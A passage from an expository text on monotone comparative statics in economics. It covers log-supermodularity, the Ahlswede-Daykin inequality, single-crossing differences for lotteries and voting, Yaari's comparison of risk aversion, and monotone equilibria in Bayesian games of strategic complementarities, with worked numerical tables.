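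To see why the condition is necessary, we can treat the second input as a parameter that is low when the firm does not use it and high when it does. By Quah and Strulovici's theorem, the average gain from the first input is a single-crossing function of this parameter for all beliefs only if the break-even odds of A against B never rise. In the table they rise from 2/3 to 2, so a firm that gives A a probability between 0.4 and 2/3 wants exactly one input. With finitely many states, if no pair has rising break-even odds, the ratio h/g in every losing state is at most the ratio in every gaining state, so a suitable λ lies between the two groups of ratios.

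The following payoffs satisfy the condition without being supermodular in both states.

| Payoff | Neither | First only | Second only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 0 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| State B | 0 | −4 | −4 | −6 |

In A, each input again adds less when the firm also uses the other, 3 instead of 4. But its loss in B shrinks by a larger proportion, from 4 to 2, so any λ between 1/2 and 3/4 works. Using only one input is never the firm's best choice, whatever it believes. It uses both if the probability of A is above 6/13, or about 0.46, and neither if the probability is lower.

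### Payoffs that multiply

Many payoffs are products, such as a profit margin times the quantity sold, or the value of a prize times the chance of winning it. For these, log-supermodularity is often easier to check than supermodularity. With any number of variables, a nonnegative function h is log-supermodular if

h(x ∧ y) h(x ∨ y) ≥ h(x) h(y).

Karlin and Rinott (1980), in *Classes of orderings of measures and related correlation inequalities*, call log-supermodularity multivariate total positivity of order two. With two inputs and positive payoffs, it means that increasing one input multiplies the payoff by a factor that never falls as the firm uses more of the other. A positive log-supermodular payoff is also quasi-supermodular, because its logarithm is supermodular and taking logarithms does not change the ranking of the options.

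A sum of log-supermodular functions need not be log-supermodular. In the next table, the first input doubles the payoff in state A and halves it in state B, while the second does the reverse.

| Payoff | Neither | First only | Second only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| State B | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Each payoff satisfies the condition with equality, since 2 × 2 = 4 × 1. Their sum violates it, since 4 × 4 is less than 5 × 5. The sum is not even quasi-supermodular, because adding either input raises it by 1 when the other input is absent and lowers it by 1 when the other is present.

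The first input multiplies the total payoff by a weighted average of its factors in the two states, which are 2 in state A and ½ in the other. Each state's weight is its share of the total payoff before the firm adds the first input. Without the second input, the shares are equal and the average factor is 1.25. With the second input, A's share is only 1/5 and the average factor is 0.8, because the second input shifts weight to the state where the first input lowers the payoff.

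If both inputs work better in the same state, the shift in weight has the opposite effect. Suppose each input halves the payoff in a slump and doubles it in a boom.

| Payoff | Neither | First only | Second only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slump | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Boom | 4 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Sum | 8 | 10 | 10 | 17 |

With neither input, the slump and the boom each contribute half of the sum, and adding the first input raises the sum from 8 to 10, a factor of 1.25. With only the second input, the boom contributes 0.8 of the sum, and adding the first input raises the sum from 10 to 17, a factor of 1.7. The sum is therefore log-supermodular, because 8 × 17 is greater than 10 × 10.

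The payoff in this table is jointly log-supermodular in the two inputs and the state. For a positive function, this means that it is log-supermodular in each pair of variables with the others fixed, including each input paired with the state. In the earlier table, no ordering of the two states satisfies this condition, because any change of state helps one input and harms the other.

Joint log-supermodularity is enough in general. Suppose that a positive payoff is log-supermodular in x, y and a single state variable s, and that raising x multiplies the payoff by some factor in each state. When y rises, this factor does not fall in any state. The weights on the states also shift, in the monotone likelihood ratio order, towards higher states, where the factor is at least as large. The average factor therefore cannot fall. With several state variables, we can sum over them one at a time, because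 the same argument applies to every pair of variables that remains.

The function we sum is the payoff multiplied by the probability p(s). With one state variable, this multiplication does not affect joint log-supermodularity. With several, the state variables can be negatively dependent under p(s), and we rule this out by assuming that they are affiliated.

### The inequality of Ahlswede and Daykin

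Mathematicians have another proof, which handles zeros as well as positive values. It uses an inequality that Ahlswede and Daykin (1978), in *An Inequality for the Weights of Two Families of Sets*, proved for functions of the subsets of a finite set. We can read a subset as a list of on-off states, where each member of the subset is a state variable that is on. Suppose that four nonnegative functions satisfy

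α(s) β(t) ≤ γ(s ∨ t) δ(s ∧ t) for all s and t.

The inequality then also holds for their totals:

Σα(s) × Σβ(s) ≤ Σγ(s) × Σδ(s).

It extends to finite distributive lattices, as Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Ahlswede-Daykin inequality* explains, so a state variable can also take more than two values.

To apply this to a firm, let φ(x, s) be its payoff from inputs x in state s, multiplied by the probability of s. Fix two input vectors x and y, and choose

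α(s) = φ(x, s), β(s) = φ(y, s), γ(s) = φ(x ∨ y, s), δ(s) = φ(x ∧ y, s).

If φ is log-supermodular in the inputs and the state jointly, these four functions satisfy the assumption. Then the product of the expected payoffs from x and y is at most the product of those from x ∨ y and x ∧ y, which means that the expected payoff is log-supermodular.

For one on-off state variable, the inequality takes only a few lines to prove. Write α₀ and α₁ for the values of α when the variable is off and on, and likewise for the other functions. Let

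a = α₀β₁, b = α₁β₀ and P = γ₁δ₀.

By assumption, neither a nor b exceeds P. Their product ab equals α₀β₀ × α₁β₁, which is at most γ₀δ₀ × γ₁δ₁, or P × γ₀δ₁. Since (P − a)(P − b) is nonnegative, if P is positive we have

a + b ≤ P + ab/P ≤ γ₁δ₀ + γ₀δ₁.

If P is zero, so are a and b, and the outer inequality still holds. Adding the other two assumptions, α₀β₀ ≤ γ₀δ₀ and α₁β₁ ≤ γ₁δ₁, gives the inequality for the totals. With several on-off variables, we sum over one at a time. The one-variable case shows that, after each step, the new functions satisfy the original assumption in the remaining variables.

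Karlin and Rinott used the continuous version of the inequality to study random variables with a log-supermodular joint density. Integrating out some of the variables leaves a log-supermodular density for the rest. For example, if three signals are affiliated, any two of them are also affiliated. Independent random variables are the simplest example of variables with such a density. Karlin and Rinott's other examples include the absolute values of some jointly normal variables.

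It is important that the function be log-supermodular in all the variables jointly, including those we integrate out. The density of the sum of two independent random vectors is

∫ f(s) g(x − s) ds,

where f and g are the densities of the two vectors. As *The stability of log-supermodularity under convolution* (2025) recalls, this integral need not be log-supermodular even if f and g both are, because g(x − s) may not be log-supermodular in x and s together. It is if the components of the second vector are independent and each has a log-concave density, meaning a density whose logarithm is concave. The integral is then log-supermodular. Normal densities are log-concave, so affiliated signals remain affiliated if we observe each with an independent, normally distributed error.

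### A proof from single crossing

Quah and Strulovici use their theory of single crossing to prove that log-supermodularity is preserved. Their aggregation theorem for states with several components (Theorem 2 in the 2012 paper) requires signed-ratio monotonicity only for pairs of states in which one is at least as high as the other in every component. It adds a similar requirement in which one component of the state replaces the parameter. If both requirements hold and the gain is a single-crossing function of the parameter and the state together, its integral over the states is a single-crossing function of the parameter. The proof integrates over one component at a time and shows that each step preserves both requirements.

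A function that never falls in the parameter or the state satisfies these requirements, and so does its product with a log-supermodular function. This is what the proof uses. Let φ(x, y, s) be positive and log-supermodular, where x and y equal 1 if the firm uses the first and second inputs and 0 if it does not. Let Q be the factor by which the first input multiplies the total payoff when y = 0, and define

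D(y) = Σ [φ(1, y, s) − Qφ(0, y, s)].

By the choice of Q, D(0) = 0. Each term in the sum equals

[φ(1, y, s)/φ(0, y, s) − Q] φ(0, y, s).

The bracket never falls as y or s rises, and φ(0, y, s) is log-supermodular. D is therefore a single-crossing function of y, so D(1) cannot be negative. This means the first input multiplies the total payoff by at least Q when the firm also uses the second.

In the example with a slump and a boom, Q is 1.25. Without the second input, the terms of D are −3 in the slump and 3 in the boom. With the second input, they are −1.5 and 6, so D rises from 0 to 4.5. The same proof works for larger groups of variables. Unlike the proof from Ahlswede and Daykin's inequality, this one requires a positive payoff, because it divides by φ.

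### Athey's theorem for log-supermodular payoffs

Theorem 1 in Athey's 2002 paper separates the payoff from the probabilities. The expected payoff is

V(x, θ) = Σ p(s | θ) v(x, s),

where x, s and θ may all have several components. If the payoff v is nonnegative and log-supermodular in x and s, and the probabilities are log-supermodular in s and θ, then V is log-supermodular in x and θ. When V is positive, the best inputs therefore rise with θ. Athey's Theorem 2, which covered the investor, allows negative payoffs and uses an ordinal condition on v. Theorem 1 requires more of the payoff but extends to several inputs and several state variables.

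A fixed cost can destroy log-supermodularity, because the property is cardinal. Subtracting 0.5 from payoffs of 1, 2, 2 and 4 gives 0.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 3.5, and 0.5 × 3.5 is less than 1.5 × 1.5. A cost that the firm pays whatever inputs it chooses does not affect its decision, so an economist can add it back before checking the condition.

The two assumptions in Theorem 1 are also a minimal pair. To see why the probabilities must be log-supermodular, suppose news changes the probabilities of a low, middle and high state from 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. This is not a likelihood ratio shift, because the middle state becomes less likely relative to the low one. Suppose also that a lower action earns 1 in the low state and nothing otherwise, while a higher action earns 0.8 in the middle state and nothing otherwise. This payoff is log-supermodular, but the news lowers the higher action's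 expected payoff from 0.32 to 0.16, while the lower action's stays at 0.3, so the best choice falls from the higher action to the lower one.

Such tests need enough choice variables and parameters. With one state variable, one of each is enough. Now suppose there are two state variables whose joint probabilities are not log-supermodular and do not depend on θ. If the firm has only one choice variable, V is still log-supermodular in x and θ, because θ has no effect. With a second choice variable, we can detect the violation by picking a payoff that is positive only when each state variable matches the corresponding choice, so that V reproduces the joint probabilities. For the same reason, we need at least two parameters to show that the payoff must be log-supermodular in several state variables.

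The test payoffs are also unusual because the firm earns money in one state and nothing in higher ones. Economists often assume that a firm earns at least as much from given inputs when the state is higher. This assumption excludes such payoffs, so log-supermodular probabilities are no longer necessary.

With one state variable, the exact requirement on beliefs becomes that 1 − F(s, θ), the probability that the state exceeds s, be log-supermodular. This is necessary because payoffs can still be zero below some state and constant from there upwards. If a lower action pays off above one level of the state and a higher action pays off only above a higher level, the choice between them depends on the ratio of the probabilities that the state exceeds each level. The requirement is sufficient because the argument about average factors needs only a first-order shift in the weights v(x, s)p(s | θ),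 which log-supermodularity of 1 − F provides when v never falls with the state.

The news in the example meets this weaker requirement because it leaves the probability of at least a middling state at 0.7 and raises the probability of a high state from 0.3 to 0.5. Similar news, which moved probability from the middle state to the high one, led the investor with gains of −1, 2 and 0.5 to invest less. Those gains cannot come from a positive, log-supermodular payoff that never falls as the state rises. With such a payoff, the larger investment would multiply the payoff by at least as much in the high state as in the middle one. The payoff being multiplied would also be at least as large in the high state, so the gain there would be at least 2 rather than 0.5.

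## Comparing lotteries: choices without a natural order

So far, the chooser has compared a higher action with a lower one, but some options have no natural order. A voter who does not know what the candidates will do in office chooses between lotteries (probability distributions over policies), and one lottery may have both a higher average and a wider spread than the other. The parameter is now the chooser's *type*, which describes tastes, and we ask how the ranking of lotteries changes with type.

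Suppose outcomes are points on a line, and a person of type θ likes outcome θ best. The loss from any other outcome is either its distance from θ or the square of that distance. The table compares getting 0 for sure with a lottery that gives −1 or 1 with equal probability.

| Advantage of the sure outcome | Type −1 | Type 0 | Type 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic loss | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Absolute loss | 0 | 1 | 0 |

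Under quadratic loss, type 1 loses 1 from the sure outcome and an average of 2 from the lottery. Under absolute loss, both figures are 1, and the middle type strictly prefers the sure outcome while the types on either side are indifferent.

Both utility functions have increasing differences over sure outcomes, and averaging preserves increasing differences. Lotteries can still cause trouble because 0 is the higher outcome when compared with −1 and the lower one when compared with 1. Under absolute loss, the advantage of 0 over −1 is −1, 1 and 1 for the three types, and its advantage over 1 is 1, 1 and −1. The first advantage rises with the type and the second falls, so their average rises and then falls. Under quadratic loss, the advantages are −1, 1, 3 and 3, 1, −1. These change at the same constant rate in opposite directions, so their average is the same for every type.

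A small change to the lotteries turns the ties into strict preferences. Let the *split lottery* give −1 and 1 with probability 1/2 each. Let the *central lottery* give 0 with probability 5/6, and −2 and 2 with probability 1/12 each.

| Advantage of the central lottery | Type −1 | Type 0 | Type 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute loss | −0.17 | 0.67 | −0.17 |
| Quadratic loss | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Cubic loss | 0.83 | −0.33 | 0.83 |

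Under absolute or cubic loss, the middle type disagrees with both of the others.

### Types that choose in intervals

In *Single-Crossing Differences in Convex Environments*, Kartik, Lee and Rappoport (2022) adapt single crossing differences to options that have no order. Exchanging two options reverses the sign of the gain, so without an order there is no reason to favour one direction. They therefore require only that, for any two options, the sign of the gain either never falls or never rises as the type increases. Gains of 1, 0, −1 across three increasing types are allowed, but gains of 0, 1, 0 or 1, −1, 1 are not.

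This property implies *interval choice*, meaning that if a low type and a high type both find an option best in a feasible set, so does every type between them. The low and high types each gain at least zero from choosing that option over any other in the set. If an intermediate type lost from the same choice, the sign of the gain would fall and then rise again as the type increases, which the property rules out. Conversely, if two types strictly prefer one option to another and a type between them has the opposite strict preference, interval choice fails when only those two options are available.

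The types' choices can also supply the missing order. Kartik and colleagues rank one option above another if the gain from it changes sign only upwards as the type rises. If no two options are equivalent for every type, their version of single crossing differences holds exactly when some order of the options makes the set of best choices rise with the type, in the strong set order, for every feasible set. Under quadratic loss, the advantage of lottery P over lottery Q is

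2θ[mean of P − mean of Q] − [mean square of P − mean square of Q].

Higher types therefore choose lotteries with higher means, even if those lotteries also have a wider spread.

### The utility functions that qualify

Kartik and colleagues prove that every comparison of lotteries has this property if and only if we can write the utility of outcome x for type θ as

v(x, θ) = g₁(x)f₁(θ) + g₂(x)f₂(θ) + h(θ),

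where f₁ and f₂ each cross zero at most once, in either direction, and satisfy a condition called *ratio ordering*. The term h(θ) is the same for every outcome, so it doesn't affect any choice. A person's ranking of lotteries then depends on only two features of each lottery, the averages of g₁ and g₂. Under quadratic loss, these are the mean and the mean square, up to constant factors.

Ratio ordering requires that

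f₁(θ)f₂(θ′) ≤ f₁(θ′)f₂(θ) for all θ < θ′,

or that the reverse inequality hold for all such pairs. (A further clause deals with some cases of equality.) If f₂ is positive, the ratio f₁/f₂ must either never fall or never rise. The weight that people put on g₁ relative to g₂ then changes in only one direction as the type rises. For quadratic loss, we can take f₁ = θ and f₂ = 1.

We can also picture f₁(θ) and f₂(θ) as the coordinates of an arrow from the origin. Ratio ordering means that the arrow always turns the same way as θ rises, through at most half a turn. The gain from one lottery over another is a weighted sum of f₁ and f₂, so it is positive when the arrow is on one side of a line through the origin and negative on the other side. An arrow that keeps turning the same way crosses such a line at most once within half a turn. If the arrow turns back, some line separates its middle position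 from the positions before and after, and the corresponding sum changes sign twice.

Quah and Strulovici's condition, signed-ratio monotonicity, restricts two gains only where they have opposite signs. That is enough to preserve single crossing when the weights are probabilities. But comparing two lotteries means subtracting one set of probabilities from another, so some weights are negative, and even two positive functions can have a weighted sum that goes from positive to negative as the type rises. Kartik and colleagues give an example in which outcomes 0, 1 and 2 have utilities 0, θ² + ½ and 2 for types θ between −1 and 1. Every type ranks 2 above 1 and 1 above 0. But the expected utility of getting 1 for sure minus that of an even chance of 0 or 2 is θ² − ½, which is ½ for types −1 and 1 but −½ for type 0.

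### Why so few forms qualify

The restriction to two terms comes from linear algebra. The next table shows how much more utility each of three outcomes gives than outcome 0 under absolute loss.

| Gain over outcome 0 | Type −1 | Type 0 | Type 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Outcome 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Outcome 2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

No row is a weighted sum of the other two. In any such case, we can find weights, some perhaps negative, that make the weighted sum of the rows zero for the two outer types but not for the middle type. Here, weights of −½, −½ and 0 on the three rows give sums of 0, 1 and 0 for the three types.

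Up to a scale factor, every such sum corresponds to a comparison of two lotteries. Outcomes with positive weights go into one lottery, outcomes with negative weights go into the other, and the outcome 0 takes the remaining probability. In the table, this gives the opening comparison of 0 for sure with an even chance of −1 or 1.

To avoid a reversal, any third row must therefore be a weighted sum of two others, which leads to the two-term formula. Under quadratic loss, the rows are (1, −1, −3), (−3, −1, 1) and (−8, −4, 0), and the third equals the first plus three times the second. Kartik and colleagues show that if the outcomes are all the real numbers and there are at least three types, quadratic loss is the only loss of the form |x − θ|ᶻ, with z > 0, that meets this condition.

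If there is a lowest type and a highest type, the condition can be stated without f₁ and f₂. After a suitable rescaling, each type's utility must be a weighted average of the lowest and highest types' utilities, with a weight on the highest type that never falls as the type rises. Quadratic loss satisfies this condition because type 0's utility, −x², is halfway between 2x − x² and −2x − x², the utilities of types 1 and −1 with constants removed. Absolute loss violates it because both outer types are indifferent between 0 for sure and the split lottery, so any weighted average of their utilities makes the two equally good, whereas type 0 strictly prefers 0.

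*Single-Crossing Differences on Distributions* (Kartik, Lee and Rappoport, 2019) connects this result to a theorem by John Harsanyi. If the middle type represents society and the other two are its members, single crossing means that society respects any preference its members share. Harsanyi showed that a society whose preferences satisfy expected utility must then maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

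Several standard models qualify. One is a buyer who gets utility θq − t from buying quantity q at total price t. Another is any utility of the form θx + g(x).

The proof requires only that, for any two options and any weights, there is a third option whose utility for every type is the weighted average of theirs. It therefore applies to some choices without uncertainty, such as choices between streams of payments. Exponential discounting, in which a payment after t periods counts δᵗ times as much as one today, violates single crossing when there are at least three dates. For example, people with a discount factor δ of 0.3 or 0.6 prefer receiving 1 today and 6 after two periods to receiving 5 after one period, but someone with a δ of 0.4 prefers the 5.

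### Voting over lotteries

In 1969, Richard Zeckhauser pointed out that majority voting over lotteries can cycle even when voting over sure outcomes does not. For example, a cycle arises when three voters of types −1, 0 and 1 with absolute loss choose among the split lottery, the central lottery and a sure policy of ½.

| Expected loss | Voter −1 | Voter 0 | Voter 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split lottery | 1 | 1 | 1 |
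| Central lottery | 1.17 | 0.33 | 1.17 |
| Policy ½ for sure | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Voters −1 and 1 prefer the split lottery to the central one, voters −1 and 0 prefer the central lottery to the sure policy, and voters 0 and 1 prefer the sure policy to the split lottery. So whichever option the group picks, a majority prefers another.

Kartik and colleagues show that this cannot happen if the voters' utility function has the two-term form with ratio ordering. Suppose there is an odd number of voters, ordered by type. If the median voter likes P at least as much as Q, there cannot be both a lower voter and a higher voter who strictly prefer Q, because the sign of P's advantage would rise and then fall. So everyone on at least one side of the median likes P at least as much as Q, and these voters and the median form a majority. The same argument works for strict preferences, so the group ranks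 all lotteries as the median voter does. Under quadratic loss, for example, the sure policy of ½ beats both lotteries in the table, and the central lottery beats the split one.

Suppose two candidates care only about winning, and each can commit to a lottery over policies. If both can offer the median voter's favourite lottery, both do so in equilibrium. If they can promise the median voter's ideal policy for certain, they do that. This holds even if voters are not risk-averse. Kartik and colleagues give an example equivalent to the utility function θx + 1/(1 + |x|), for policies between −1 and 1 and voters of types −1, 0 and 1. The voter of type 1 gets 1.17 from a sure policy of ½ and 1.25 from an even chance of 0 or 1, so she prefers the gamble. The two-term form still holds, and both candidates promise the median voter's ideal policy, 0.

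With absolute loss, the median voter's preference may not determine the outcome. If the candidates can offer only the split lottery or the central one, both offer the split lottery, although the median voter prefers the central one. If they can also offer the sure policy of ½, there is no pure-strategy equilibrium, because each offer loses to one of the others.

### When not every lottery is possible

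The characterisation is strict because it covers every pair of lotteries. Weaker conditions can be enough when the setting limits which lotteries arise. Kartik and colleagues consider a sender who knows the type θ and sends a costless message to a receiver, who then acts. If the sender doesn't know the receiver's preferences, each message leads to a lottery over actions.

Suppose the receiver adds an unknown bias to their estimate of θ. A message that leads to a higher estimate then shifts the whole distribution of actions upwards, so one lottery first-order dominates the other. Strictly increasing differences over sure actions are therefore enough for the types that send each message to form an interval, ignoring messages that every type regards as equivalent. If the receiver's sensitivity to the estimate is also unknown, the lotteries can differ in spread as well. Then, if low and high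 types strictly prefer one lottery and a middle type strictly prefers another, some distribution of receivers leads to an equilibrium in which the low and high types send one message and the middle type sends another.

One can also require intervals in only one feasible set. *Herding with Multiple States* (2026), where the unknown state replaces the type, requires only that the states in which a given action is the unique best choice form an interval. This can hold even when single crossing differences fail. For example, suppose people with absolute loss can choose the outcomes −1 and 1 for sure, as well as the split and central lotteries. Types −1 and 1 then pick their favourite outcomes and type 0 picks the central lottery, so the reversal between the two lotteries no longer affects anyone's choice.

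### Comparing attitudes to risk

Another restriction is to compare lotteries only with sure outcomes. Menahem Yaari used such comparisons in 1969 to define differences in risk aversion. Person A is less risk-averse than person B if B weakly prefers a sure outcome to a lottery whenever A does, and strictly prefers it whenever A does.

Curello and colleagues prove that this comparison is closely tied to signed-ratio monotonicity. Let U(x, θ) be type θ's utility from outcome x, for a finite number of outcomes of any kind. Higher types are at least as risk-averse as lower ones, in Yaari's sense, if and only if two conditions hold:

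1. For any outcomes x and y, the gain U(y, θ) − U(x, θ) is a single-crossing function of θ.
2. For each y, the gains from y over all the other outcomes satisfy signed-ratio monotonicity.

The proof rewrites Yaari's definition. Take a sure outcome y and a lottery that gives each outcome x with probability p(x). Because the probabilities add up to one, the advantage of the sure outcome is

U(y, θ) − Σ p(x)U(x, θ) = Σ p(x)[U(y, θ) − U(x, θ)].

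By Yaari's definition, higher types are at least as risk-averse as lower types exactly when this advantage is a single-crossing function of θ for every y and every set of probabilities. This requirement is equivalent to the two conditions by the corrected version of Quah and Strulovici's theorem, with the lottery's possible outcomes as the states and their probabilities as the beliefs.

Condition 1 also applies with x and y exchanged, so the gain and its negative must both be single-crossing functions. The sign of the gain therefore cannot change as θ rises. This means all types must rank sure outcomes in the same way, unlike the voters, who each had a different favourite.

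A second proof uses a theorem that John Pratt published in 1964. For three outcomes x, y and z, in order from worst to best, signed-ratio monotonicity requires that

[U(z, θ) − U(y, θ)] / [U(y, θ) − U(x, θ)]

never rise with θ. By Pratt's theorem, this condition and a common ranking of sure outcomes are together equivalent to Yaari's comparison. They are also equivalent to the less risk-averse person's utility being an increasing convex transformation of the other's. For smooth utility functions of money, they mean that the less risk-averse person's absolute risk aversion is no higher at any amount.

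Suppose a low type's utilities from prizes of 0, 50 and 100 are 0, 5 and 10, and a high type's are 0, 3 and 4. As the type rises, the gain from 50 over 0 falls from 5 to 3, so utility does not have increasing differences. But the ratio of the gain from 100 over 50 to the gain from 50 over 0 also falls, from 5/5 to 1/3. If a gamble pays 100 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise, the low type prefers it to a sure 50, with an expected utility of 6 against 5, and the high type prefers the sure 50, with 3 against 2.4.

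Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025), in *Outside options and risk attitude*, prove Pratt's theorem for outcomes of any kind and apply it to a person who may have a fallback after seeing a lottery's result. Suppose the person's utility equals the money received, and a fallback worth 20 is available half the time. An even chance of 0 or 100 is then worth 55 instead of 50, while a sure 50 is still worth 50.

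In general, let F(v) be the probability that the fallback is worth at most v, including the case of no fallback. Raising an outcome's utility slightly from v matters only if the person would keep that outcome, so it raises expected utility at the rate F(v). This rate never falls as v rises, which makes the transformation convex and the person less risk-averse. Changing the fallback's distribution from F to G makes the person even less risk-averse if G(v)/F(v) never falls as v rises. Athey's result for gains with a single peak used the same condition on cumulative probabilities.

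Yaari's comparison does not ensure interval choice when both options are risky. People with utility −e^(−rz) from an amount z have absolute risk aversion r at every amount, so those with a higher r are more risk-averse in Yaari's sense. Suppose they choose between an even chance of 1 or 3 and a lottery that pays 2 with probability 11/12 and nothing otherwise. People with r below about 0.69 choose the even chance, which has the higher average. People with r above about 1.10 also choose it, because it always pays at least 1. Those in between choose the other lottery.

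## An investment game with private signals

Most of the problems so far had a single chooser. In a game, a player is also uncertain about the actions of others, who choose based on their own private information. A player's *type* now means whatever that player privately knows, such as a signal about demand.

Suppose player 1, who has no private information, is deciding whether to invest. Player 2 is type A or type B with equal probability. The table shows player 1's gain from investing.

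| Player 1's gain from investing | Player 2 does not invest | Player 2 invests |
|---|---|---|
| Player 2 is of type A | 4 | 1 |
| Player 2 is of type B | −2 | −2 |

If player 1 knew player 2's type, the best reply would be to invest against type A and not to invest against type B, whichever action player 2 took. So for each known type, the best reply never falls when player 2 switches from not investing to investing. But when player 1 doesn't know the type, the best reply can fall. If neither type invests at first and then type A alone starts to, player 1's average gain from investing drops from 1 to −0.5, and the best reply changes from investing to not investing.

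As a result, the game may have no equilibrium in pure strategies, so that in any equilibrium at least one player randomises. Suppose type A gains 1 from investing if player 1 invests and loses 1 otherwise, while type B always loses by investing. If player 1 invests, so does type A, and then player 1 would do better not to. If player 1 doesn't invest, neither does type A, and then player 1 would do better to invest. In the only equilibrium, player 1 invests with probability 1/2 and type A with probability 2/3. If both players knew player 2's type, there would be a pure equilibrium in either case, with both investing if the type was A and neither investing if it was B.

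In the two-state example near the start, single crossing survived averaging if the loss in one state shrank by at least as large a proportion as the gain in the other. That condition is not enough here. Suppose player 1's loss against type B shrinks by 80%, from 2 to 0.4, when type B invests, while the gain against type A shrinks by only 75% when type A invests. If both types start investing, player 1's average gain is still positive, at 0.3. But a strategy specifies a separate action for each type, so type A can start investing while type B does not, and the average gain is then −0.5, as before.

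When only type A changes its action, player 1's loss from investing against type B stays fixed, so any fall in the gain against type A can reverse player 1's choice for some beliefs. In the table, this happens whenever the probability of type A is between 1/3 and 2/3. We need something close to increasing differences to rule out such reversals for all beliefs and all strategies.

### Vives's approach

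In a *game of strategic complementarities*, each player's largest and smallest best replies do not fall when the other players' strategies rise. The game above lacks this property, although it satisfies the ordinal version for each known type.

Vives (1990), in *Nash equilibrium with strategic complementarities*, studies such games without assuming that payoffs are single-peaked. For games with private information, the approach uses the cardinal conditions that, whatever the players' types, each player's payoff is supermodular in the player's own action and has increasing differences in that action and the others' actions. With two players, player 1's expected gain from a higher action is a weighted sum of the gains against each type of player 2. If one of these types chooses a higher action, the gain against it does not fall and the other gains stay the same. The weights do not depend on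 player 2's strategy, so the sum does not fall either. The Bayesian game therefore inherits supermodularity from the games with known types, as Vives and Vravosinos put it. This argument needs no assumption about the players' beliefs.

We next order strategies type by type, calling one strategy higher than another if every type's action is at least as high under it. Some strategies are not comparable, such as investing only when the type is high and investing only when it is low. But every collection of strategies has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound, so the set of strategies is a *complete lattice*. For these two strategies, the least upper bound is to invest whatever the type, and the greatest lower bound is never to invest.

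Alfred Tarski proved in 1955 that a nondecreasing function f from a complete lattice to itself has a largest and a smallest fixed point, meaning a point where f(s) = s. To find the largest, let S be the set of points with f(s) ≥ s, and let s̄ be its least upper bound. For every s in S, s̄ ≥ s, so f(s̄) ≥ f(s) ≥ s. So f(s̄) is an upper bound of S, and f(s̄) ≥ s̄ because s̄ is the least upper bound. Applying f to both sides gives f(f(s̄)) ≥ f(s̄), so f(s̄) is in S and therefore f(s̄) ≤ s̄. Hence f(s̄) = s̄. Every fixed point belongs to S, so s̄ is the largest.

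In a game, s lists the strategies of all the players, and f(s) lists their largest best replies to s. Since f is nondecreasing, s̄ is an equilibrium. It is also the largest one, because in any equilibrium each player's strategy is at most the largest best reply to the others. Using smallest best replies gives the smallest equilibrium.

The argument does not require best replies to be continuous. Suppose two identical players each choose a number between 0 and 1, and plot one player's best reply against the other's action. The graph starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. If the graph never falls, any jumps are upward, so it can't jump from above the diagonal to below it and must meet the diagonal somewhere. A best reply that jumps down could miss the diagonal, as player 1's did in the opening example, where type A copied player 1's action.

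Vives's approach does not use any ordering of the types, so the equilibria it finds need not be monotone in type. Suppose a player of type θ gains

θ + (1 if the other player invests) − 1

from investing. Player 2's type is 1.1 or −0.1, so player 2 always invests when high and never when low. Player 1's type is 0.4 or 0.3, and the two players' types are usually opposite: whichever type player 1 has, the chance that both are high or both are low is 0.2. Player 1 gains 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4 from investing when high and 0.3 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.1 when low. In the only equilibrium, player 1 invests only when low.

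### Equilibria that are monotone in type

*Monotone equilibria in Bayesian games of strategic complementarities* (Van Zandt and Vives, 2007) adds assumptions about types that rule this out. *Games of Strategic Complementarities* (Vives, 2007) summarises the conditions as follows.

1. Each player's payoff is supermodular in that player's own action and has increasing differences in that action and the actions of the others.
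2. Each player's payoff also has increasing differences in that player's own action and the types of all the players.
3. When a player's type rises, the player's beliefs about the other types rise in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance.

The two shops deciding whether to open late met these conditions. In the example with opposite types, player 1's beliefs violated the third.

Under these assumptions, the game has a largest and a smallest equilibrium, and both are in monotone strategies. Van Zandt and Vives prove this by constructing the two equilibria. To find the largest, they start with every type of every player taking the highest possible action, then repeatedly replace each player's strategy with the largest best reply to the current strategies.

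Strategies never rise in this process. The first replies cannot exceed the highest actions, and when the other players' strategies fall, a player's next reply falls or stays the same. The strategies also stay monotone in type, because the starting strategies are constant and, under the assumptions about types, the largest best reply to monotone strategies is also monotone. With finitely many actions and types, the process stops at an equilibrium. With a continuum of actions, the strategies converge to one if payoffs are continuous in the actions.

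No equilibrium is higher than this one. Every equilibrium lies below the starting strategies. If an equilibrium lies below the strategies in one round, the players' replies in the next round are at least as high as their largest best replies to that equilibrium, so the equilibrium lies below the new replies too. A similar process starting from the lowest actions produces the smallest equilibrium.

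We can run the process for two players who each decide whether to invest. A player who invests gains θ if the other player also invests and θ − 1 otherwise, where θ is 0.4 for a high type and −0.1 for a low type. Each player assigns probability 0.7 to the other having the same type.

| Strategy of the other player | Gain of a high type | Gain of a low type | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always invest | 0.4 | −0.1 | Invest if high |
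| Invest if high | 0.1 | −0.8 | Invest if high |
| Never invest | −0.6 | −1.1 | Never invest |

If the process starts with everyone investing, low types drop out in the first round. A high type then expects the other player to invest with probability 0.7 and still gains 0.4 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.1 from investing, so the process stops with only high types investing. If it starts with nobody investing, it stops at once, because no type gains by investing alone.

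In this game, one player's investment never harms the other. In such cases, as Vives notes, the largest equilibrium is best for every player and the smallest is worst. High types earn 0.1 on average in the largest equilibrium and nothing in the smallest, while low types earn nothing in either.

The same process limits what players might do even if they don't expect an equilibrium. Low types lose by investing no matter what they expect the other player to do, so a rational low type never invests. High types may invest or not, depending on what they expect. Roberts and Milgrom (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, show that in general the largest and smallest equilibria are also the highest and lowest strategies consistent with common knowledge that everyone is rational. The paper applies the theory to bank runs, arms races and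 the adoption of new technology, among other problems.

### The equilibria in between

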